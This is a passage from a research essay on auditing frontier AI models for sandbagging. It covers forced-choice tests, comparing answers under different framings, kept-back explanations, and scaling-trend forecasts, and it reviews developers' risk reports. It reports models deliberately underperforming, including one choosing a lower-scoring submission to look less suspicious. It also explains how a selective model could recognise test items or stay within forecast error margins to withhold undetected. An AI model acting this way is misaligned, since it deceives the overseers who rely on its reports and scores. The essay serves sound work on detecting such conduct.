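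If the observer can explain a phenomenon that the assistant claims not to understand, the network can express the explanation in at least one role. The assistant might still be unable to give that explanation, because the training may have created the ability instead of revealing it. The tests also covered only the assistant's own behaviour, so an observer might be less useful for questions about alloys.

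#### Forced choices

An auditor who has the true explanation can turn the question into a multiple-choice test by adding false explanations. A score well below chance would suggest that the subject recognised the true explanations and avoided them.

Giving each question two options rather than ten makes it easier to catch a subject that avoids the truth only some of the time. With 30 questions and ten options each, an ignorant subject would get every question wrong about 4% of the time, so only a score of zero would be significantly below chance at the usual 5% level. With two options each, ten or fewer correct answers would be enough.

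So far, this approach has failed with small models. *Below-Chance Blindness* tested three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters on 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects. When the experimenter told them to underperform, none of the twelve combinations of model and subject scored below the chance level of 10%, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Two of the models largely ignored the instruction.

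Those two models did know enough to avoid correct answers. With a prompt to choose the least likely option, the Qwen model's accuracy fell as low as 2.4%, and the Phi model's fell to 3.0%. The general instruction to underperform didn't lead them to use that knowledge.

When instructed to underperform, the third model, Llama-3-8B, did so mostly by favouring options in the middle of the list. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, rotated the options to test whether the model was responding to their position or their content. The model chose option E 51.2% of the time before the rotation and 49.9% afterwards. With the options rotated, it was right 72.1% of the time when the correct answer was E, but only 4.3% of the time when it was A. Its overall accuracy without the instruction had been 38.0%.

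A sudden preference for certain positions could therefore be another sign of sandbagging. The evidence is limited, though, because only one model behaved this way and a planned test of individual questions was inconclusive. Cacioli also warns that more sophisticated models may not take this shortcut. A frontier subject could avoid both signs by choosing options at random, so a score at chance doesn't show that it is ignorant.

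#### The same question in different settings

An auditor can ask each question twice, once as an exam question and once as a message from, say, an engineer with a broken pump, and measure how much of the true explanation each answer contains. If the subject doesn't know why an alloy cracks, the framing shouldn't affect its score. The casual version should not list possible answers, because that would make it look like a test.

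Suppose the auditor does this with 30 phenomena. The subject explains nine of them only in the casual setting and one only in the formal setting, and does equally well in both on the rest. If the setting made no difference, a split at least this favourable to the casual setting would occur about 1% of the time. The auditor should also test models that nobody suspects, since formal wording may make some questions harder to understand.

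Even a clear difference may have an innocent cause. If the formal prompt mentions that a high score will delay the model's release, the subject may conclude that the user wants a low score and aim for one to be helpful. The auditor should remove ambiguous cues and repeat the test, changing one thing at a time. If the difference disappears when the prompt makes it clear that the user wants a full answer, confusion becomes a more plausible explanation. But a subject that withholds on purpose may also answer more fully after that change, so the auditor should test several changes before deciding.

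### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

An auditor might also judge an explanation by whether someone learns something from it. Schut and colleagues (2025) did this with chess in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They searched AlphaZero's internal activity for patterns connected with its choice of moves. They kept the concepts that were rare in human games and that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples.

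Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero would have chosen, and tried new positions. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. The group was very small and practice may have helped, but the result is evidence that the examples conveyed something true and useful about the game.

The researchers had deliberately discarded concepts that the weaker version of AlphaZero couldn't learn, and no one could have detected this from the grandmasters' improved scores. If a teacher who leaves material out raises a pupil's score from 30% to 45%, the pupil has no way of knowing that a fuller lesson would have raised it to 60%.

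NSG has the same limitation, because it too measures only improvement. An auditor who has kept back the true explanation can make the missing comparison by giving the subject's explanation to one group of observers and the true one to another. If the first group reaches 45% and the second 60%, the subject's explanation lacks something that the true one contains, and the auditor can look for it.

### Thirty kept-back explanations

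In the invented audit, the subject claimed ignorance of 45 of the 60 phenomena that the baseline couldn't explain. Suppose the auditor now collects 50 more phenomena that the baseline can't explain but whose true explanations the auditor has kept back. The subject's performance on related tasks shows that it has the knowledge needed to explain 30 of them. When asked, it explains all 30 as well as the auditor could.

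The same calculation used for the 140 covered phenomena gives the auditor 95% confidence that the subject withholds less than about 9.5% of what it knows on phenomena like these. This bound is looser than the earlier 2.1% because the sample is smaller, but it applies to phenomena the baseline can't explain.

This result is compatible with the subject leaving 45 of the 60 phenomena unexplained. If the subject withholds 9.5% of what it knows and has explained 15 phenomena, it knows the explanations for about 16.6, since 16.6 × 0.905 is about 15. It would then be withholding fewer than two explanations and would lack more than 43 others. On this reading, the peer knew more than the subject about most of the 12 phenomena that the peer explained and the subject didn't.

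The bound applies to the 60 only if the subject can't tell the kept-back phenomena from the others. A selective subject could recognise a question with a short, definite answer as a test and explain it fully, then stay silent on the real cases. If it recognised 20 of the 30 as tests, only the other 10 would be informative, and the bound would rise to 26%. If it recognised all 30, none would be informative about the 45 silences.

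The auditor should mix phenomena that have known explanations with phenomena that don't, and present them all in the same format, so that the subject is less able to tell them apart. A peer model can then try to guess which ones have known explanations. If it guesses better than chance, the subject probably can too, and the auditor should rewrite the questions. If the peer fails, the subject may still succeed, especially if it recognises something from its training data.

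The kept-back phenomena must also resemble the 60, but they may not. They are probably easier, because someone has already explained them. First Proof limited its proofs to a few pages, and many of the February questions came from small steps in larger projects. The subject had the knowledge to explain 30 of the 50 kept-back phenomena (60%), but it explained only 15 of the 60 (25%).

The choice of the 30 phenomena may also have biased the result. The auditor chose phenomena for which the subject had revealed its knowledge in related tasks. If the subject hid its knowledge of a phenomenon in those tasks as well as in its explanations, that phenomenon would be among the 20 the auditor excluded. The 9.5% bound therefore doesn't cover such cases.

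The model being tested may also be open in general but withhold what it knows about one field, such as computer security. If only 5 of the 30 phenomena were about security, five clean results would leave a bound of 45% for that field. The auditor would need clean results on 30 security phenomena to lower that bound to 9.5%. Lowering the overall bound to 5% would take 59 clean results.

Finding enough suitable questions is hard. Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might produce only a few a year, and a question can't be reused once its answer is public. Planted causes and CHIVE investigations are much easier to produce, but they mainly test explanations of the subject's own behaviour. A clean result on these tests may not apply to chemistry or mathematics.

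The auditor can avoid much of the doubt about resemblance by randomly choosing some of the 45 phenomena on which the subject was silent and paying experts to find the true explanations afterwards. The subject couldn't have recognised these phenomena as tests, because nobody had the answers when it was asked. Suppose the experts explain ten of them, and tests with tasks, forced choices and different settings find no sign that the subject knew any of the explanations. If those tests never missed hidden knowledge, the auditor could be 95% confident that the subject had withheld at most 10 of the 45 explanations. In practice the tests would miss some hidden knowledge, and the experts might fail on exactly the phenomena that only the frontier model understands. The auditor should count those failures as unresolved and not replace them with easier cases.

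## Testing against what scaling trends predict

Peer models and kept-back explanations are useful only where someone other than the subject knows the explanation. A *scaling expectation* does not require this. It is a forecast of how well the subject should explain a set of phenomena, extrapolated from how well less capable models explain them. An auditor can then notice when the subject explains less than expected, even if nobody else understands the phenomena.

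### Making the forecast

The auditor needs a series of models that runs from weak to nearly as capable as the subject, preferably all trained by one developer in much the same way. Each model explains the same phenomena under the same prompt. The auditor scores the explanations by how well they help the same observers predict outcomes, plots each model's score against a measure of its capability, fits a line, and extends it to the subject's capability level.

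The choice of capability measure matters because the subject may be able to distort some measures. If the auditor places the subject on the plot by its benchmark score, and the subject also underperforms on that benchmark, it will look less capable and the forecast will be too low. The amount of computation used in training is safer, because the subject can't change it. Another option is *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text before its developer turns it into an assistant.

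The forecast also needs a margin of error. For a straight line through *n* models, the standard deviation of the forecast at capability *x* is

forecast deviation = s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where *s* is the typical distance of the models' scores from the line, xᵢ is the capability of each model and x̄ is their average. The last term grows with the square of the subject's distance from that average, so the forecast is vaguest for a subject far ahead of the series.

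In the invented audit, the subject explained 15 of the 60 phenomena that the baseline couldn't. Suppose the trend predicts 35. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 15 phenomena, the shortfall of 20 is 1.3 standard deviations. An honest subject would fall at least that far short about 9% of the time, so the result means little. If the standard deviation is 7, the shortfall is 2.9 standard deviations, which an honest subject would reach only about 0.2% of the time, and the auditor should look for a reason.

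Those percentages hold only if the auditor knows the standard deviation. If the auditor estimates it from a line fitted to only six models, allowing for error in the estimate changes them to about 13% and 2%.

The margin of error also lets the subject withhold some explanations undetected. Suppose the auditor flags shortfalls of more than two standard deviations, and the subject can explain 35 phenomena. It could withhold 14 explanations without being flagged if the standard deviation is 7, and 30 if it is 15.

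A reliable forecast would also change how suspicious the auditor should be of each "I don't know". In the earlier calculation, an auditor who was 25% sure that the subject knew an explanation put the chance of withholding at 3%. A forecast of 35 out of 60 would raise that 25% to 58%, and the chance of withholding to 12%.

The auditor should leave the baseline out of the series. The 60 phenomena are the ones the baseline failed to explain, so its score on them is zero by selection. Including that zero would make the line too steep and the forecast too high, and honest subjects would appear to fall short of the forecast. The series therefore must consist of models stronger than the baseline, and the auditor has less reason to trust those models.

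### Whether explanations improve with scale

The best available data are the NSG scores in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. The table lists them by model family, in order of increasing size or tier.

| Family | NSG |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (0.6 to 32 billion parameters) | 11.0%, 15.8%, 24.2%, 29.2%, 33.9%, 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 (1 to 27 billion parameters) | 17.5%, 36.5%, 33.7%, 34.9% |
| GPT-5 (nano, mini, GPT-5.2) | 32.8%, 34.3%, 34.7% |
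| Claude 4.5 (Haiku, Sonnet, Opus) | 26.8%, 33.8%, 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 (Flash, Pro) | 30.8%, 28.4% |

Explanations improve with each larger model in the Qwen family, but the proprietary models show no clear trend. The researchers suggest that weak models explain themselves poorly and that size stops mattering much beyond a modest level of capability. According to the same paper, one earlier study found that explanations became more faithful as models grew, another found mixed results, and a third found that they became less faithful.

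An auditor can test a forecasting method on a model whose score is already known. A line fitted to the scores of the five smaller Qwen models, against the logarithm of model size, rises about 5 points each time the size doubles. It predicts 39.6% for the largest model, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The actual score was 35.6%, which is 2.1 standard deviations lower. A rule that flags anything more than two standard deviations from the prediction would have flagged this model for withholding, although it had no clear reason to withhold on these tasks. A 95% prediction interval that accounts for the small number of models runs from about 34% to 45% and just includes the actual score.

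The same method fails badly for Gemma. A line through its two smallest models predicts about 63% for the largest, which scored 34.9%. With only two points, the auditor also cannot estimate the margin of error.

In the Claude family, Opus's NSG was 5.4 points below that of the smaller Sonnet, largely because observers predicted Opus better without explanations. They were right 74.0% of the time about Opus and 72.5% about Sonnet, which left Opus's explanations less room to improve accuracy. With explanations, accuracy was almost the same for both models, at 81.4% for Opus and 81.8% for Sonnet. If observers had started at 72.5% for Opus too and reached the same final accuracy, its NSG would have been 32.2%. The auditor should therefore check whether the subject was simply easier to predict before treating a shortfall as withholding.

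Training affects the scores as well. The researchers examined checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open model, and found signs that explanations became more faithful during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. More reasoning before answering made little difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and no clear difference for GPT-5.2. Two models of the same size may therefore score differently because their developers trained them differently, and a forecast based on size alone can't account for that difference.

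A flat trend can still be useful. The eight proprietary models averaged 31.2%, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. If the next such model came from the same distribution, it would have about a 5% chance of scoring below 25%, so an auditor could use 25% as a threshold. But the forecast may be so tight because these tasks require little of what separates frontier models from weaker ones. The model being tested could pass while withholding explanations that only it could give.

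An older experiment had different models explain the same neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe what activates individual neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much older model. GPT-4 then used each description to predict the neuron's activity, and the score was the correlation between predicted and real activity. OpenAI, where the researchers worked, reported that the average score rose with the capability of the model writing the descriptions. GPT-4's descriptions were still worse than those written by people, and most scored poorly.

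Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* describes the improvement as slow and reports an average score of only 0.147 for neurons in the tenth layer. The method also worked less well on neurons from larger models. An auditor who asks each model in a series to explain its own internals could therefore see scores fall because the task gets harder, even if every model explains as well as it can.

A rising score may not mean better explanations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested GPT-4's descriptions of neurons and found high error rates even among the most confident ones. It also found little or no evidence that the neurons had the causal role described.

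### How predictable test scores are

There is much more evidence about test scores than about explanations, and whether that evidence is encouraging depends on what an auditor tries to forecast. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen steadily in recent years. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI used data up to December 2025 to estimate that it rises about 15 points a year, and a later estimate was 14. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. At 15 points a year, the best score should have reached about 166 by September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 167.

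Even this index has had a break in its trend. Epoch AI found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Extending that rate from GPT-4's score of 125.8 in March 2023 gives about 153 for September 2026, which is 14 points too low. An auditor using that forecast could have missed substantial underperformance.

Scores on a single test can jump much faster. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The best AI score at its release in March 2026 was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. If Astra had deliberately scored 30%, it would have matched Opus 5 and far exceeded what the March scores suggested.

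Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different *harness*, the software that runs a model and manages what stays in its context. The 37-point difference came from the harness, so an auditor has to use the same one for the whole series. A subject may seem to fall short only because the harness suits it less well than it suited its predecessors.

The index is steadier partly because it averages many tests, so slow progress on some offsets jumps on others. Knowledge that only the frontier model has in one field probably behaves more like the score on a single test.

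In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study changed as pretraining loss fell, to see how often performance on individual tasks is predictable. On 18 of the tasks, or 39%, the scores closely fitted a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, varied too much to forecast, showed no trend, or stayed low before rising suddenly.

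The experimental set-up also affected the trends. Scores on a test of common-sense questions changed direction in one study but improved steadily in another, which used more answer choices. Scores on a test of yes-or-no questions appeared to show no trend in one study because its models covered too narrow a range of loss. An auditor's series should therefore contain models of widely different capability, but the weakest may be unable to explain any of the 60 phenomena.

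The choice of text for measuring the loss can also change the forecast. Lourie and colleagues compared the sentence-completion scores of two groups of models, each trained on a different collection of web text. When they measured the loss on one of those collections, both groups followed the same line. When they measured it on computer code, one group seemed much better than the other at the same loss. Two auditors using different but reasonable measures of capability might therefore predict different scores for the same subject. An auditor should choose the measure before seeing the subject's scores and check whether another measure would lead to the same conclusion.

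These results come from only two earlier projects, and the models in one of them had at most a billion parameters. Lourie and colleagues think that better methods may make downstream forecasts more reliable. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), carefully chosen metrics can remove some but not all of the irregularity. The paper also cites a finding that pretraining loss tracks capability when the pretraining data stay the same, even if the models' size and architecture change. A developer could use this to forecast a new model from smaller ones trained on the same data, but an outside auditor who has to combine models from several companies could not.

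### When a clean trend misleads

#### The earlier models also withheld

If earlier models withheld explanations, a trend fitted to them underestimates how many the subject knows. Suppose each earlier model gave only 70% of the explanations it knew, and the subject knows 50 of the 60. The trend then predicts that the subject will give 35. If it does, it appears to withhold nothing, although it has withheld 15. If it gives only 15, the auditor sees a shortfall of 20, although the subject has withheld 35.

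The comparison detects only how much more the subject withholds than its predecessors did. If every generation withholds a little more than the last, the trend line includes that increase, and every generation may appear to perform as predicted.

Very weak models are less likely to have withheld anything on purpose, so the auditor might fit the trend to them alone, but this requires extrapolating further. Using only the three smallest Qwen models to forecast the largest gives a prediction of about 38%, close to the actual 35.6%. But with so few models, the 95% prediction interval extends 65 percentage points on each side, which covers every NSG from zero to 100%. Using all five smaller models gave an interval of only 6 points on each side, but the strongest of those had almost half as many parameters as the model under test.

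#### The knowledge is new

A trend is least informative when no earlier model could explain anything. In the official FrontierMath Erdős run, four models solved none of the 68 problems and Astra solved two. A line fitted to the four zeros predicts another zero, with no apparent margin of error. Astra's score would have matched that prediction if it had claimed to solve nothing.

Partial credit can sometimes reveal progress that a simple count misses. If earlier models identified salt as a cause of the alloy's cracking, and later ones explained more of the mechanism, the auditor could extrapolate from the quality of their incomplete explanations. But Lourie and colleagues note that some abilities still appear suddenly even when researchers change the metric. An explanation that depends on one new idea may also appear suddenly, because there may be no useful partial version for weaker models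 to give.

#### The shortfall has no address

In the invented audit, the subject gave about 20 fewer explanations than forecast, but it claimed to be unable to explain 45 phenomena. Even if withholding accounts for the whole shortfall, an auditor who picked one of the 45 at random would have only a 44% chance of picking one the subject could explain.

Dividing the audit into fields makes each forecast less precise relative to its size. Suppose the 60 phenomena are split equally among six fields and the forecast errors in those fields are independent. A standard deviation of 7 for the total then becomes 2.9 for each field, where the trend predicts 5.8 explanations. If the model explained none of the security phenomena, it would fall only 2.0 standard deviations short of the forecast. Even if the model were honest in all six fields, at least one field would fall that far short about 12% of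 the time.

Comparing totals can also miss withholding in one field if the subject does well enough in the others. A subject that could explain 45 of the 60 might withhold all ten explanations about security and still reach the predicted 35. The auditor would see no shortfall, even with a perfect forecast of what an ordinary model of that capability could explain.

The auditor could start looking for the missing explanations among the 12 phenomena that the peer explained and the subject did not. If a correct explanation is available, the auditor could also train the subject on it and see whether its explanations of related phenomena suddenly improve. Taylor and colleagues found that looking for unusually large gains after training was somewhat effective against sandbagging but could produce false alarms. The scaling trend may help the auditor judge a gain, since a model that quickly rises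 to the score the trend predicts is more suspicious than one that improves slightly.

### How developers use expected trends

In several documents, Anthropic has used trends as evidence that its models don't sandbag. These arguments concern performance on tests and practical tasks, so applying them to explanations is an inference.

In its pilot risk report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) argued that the model was unreliable on complex tasks and probably wasn't faking this. Reliability had improved gradually from one model to the next. If the unreliability were faked, models would have had to quickly become reliable, and also able and inclined to hide it. Anthropic said that without experience of similar earlier models, it would have been somewhat more concerned about sandbagging and would have wanted more evidence from the model's internals.

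This argument is reasonable when a model is a small step from well-understood predecessors. It is weaker when the step in capability is large, and it assumes that the predecessors were not faking their unreliability. Anthropic's other reasons for confidence included that it had tried extensively to train Opus 4 to perform well and that the model's unreliability limited how widely the company used it.

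In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied on a related comparison to assess whether Claude Opus 4.6 might deliberately do poor work on AI safety research. It noted that scores on safety-related tasks had improved across models in much the same way as scores on general capability tasks. But it was not confident that unusually poor performance in one area of research would reveal sandbagging, because research areas differ widely in difficulty and in the tools they require.

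The same report gives an example of how easily auditors can confuse sandbagging with ordinary weakness. An earlier automated audit correctly identified seven of ten odd behaviours that researchers had induced in Claude Sonnet 3.5 through its instructions. The three it missed included a passive form of research sandbagging.

A developer can also look for a decline within a single training run. As thezvi reports, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for signs of sandbagging. The transcripts came from two partly trained snapshots of Opus 4.6, the final version of Opus 4.6, and a version trained only to be helpful. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging by Opus 4.6.

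Anthropic used a trend most explicitly in its April 2026 alignment risk update for Claude Mythos Preview. The company had tested whether the model could carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. A misaligned model might deliberately fail this test to seem less dangerous. On one version, SHADE-Arena, earlier models succeeded about 0% of the time when reasoning at length, while Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. Anthropic considered this progression plausible and doubted that the model could have adjusted its performance to be "better than prior models, but not suspiciously so".

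The update gives no advance forecast or margin of error for this comparison, so it is hard to tell which scores would have been suspicious. A rise from nearly zero is also hard to extrapolate. The transcripts show no plan to aim for a plausible score, which gives some support to the assumption that a model can't do so. But Cedar, the sandbagging model in the auditing game, hid its ability by imitating a weaker model. The red team had trained Cedar to do this, so its behavior shows that a model can do it, but not that Mythos Preview would do it unprompted.

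Two other tests didn't fit the expected pattern. Opus 4.6 did better than the newer Mythos Preview at keeping a password secret over long conversations and at performing a harmless action at a specified low rate. Anthropic called this surprising and examined the transcripts. In the password test, Mythos Preview was about as good as earlier models or slightly better in most situations, but it was weaker than Opus 4.6 when the investigator wrote the beginning of its reply. Opus 4.5 had the same weakness. In the low-rate test, Mythos Preview tended to reconsider whenever its chosen procedure called for the action, and then didn't perform it.

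These details made an innocent explanation more likely than the totals alone did, but Anthropic said it couldn't rule out sandbagging on these tests. In one transcript from a separate sandbagging evaluation, Mythos Preview had several submissions with an unfair advantage and deliberately picked a lower-scoring one to look less suspicious. Anthropic remained moderately confident that sandbagging hadn't undermined its results, but less so than for previous models.

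In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic described Mythos 5's abilities in AI research as "on the expected trendline of improvement". This was a claim about capability, not a test for sandbagging. A more capable model that deliberately underperformed to match the trend would produce the same result.
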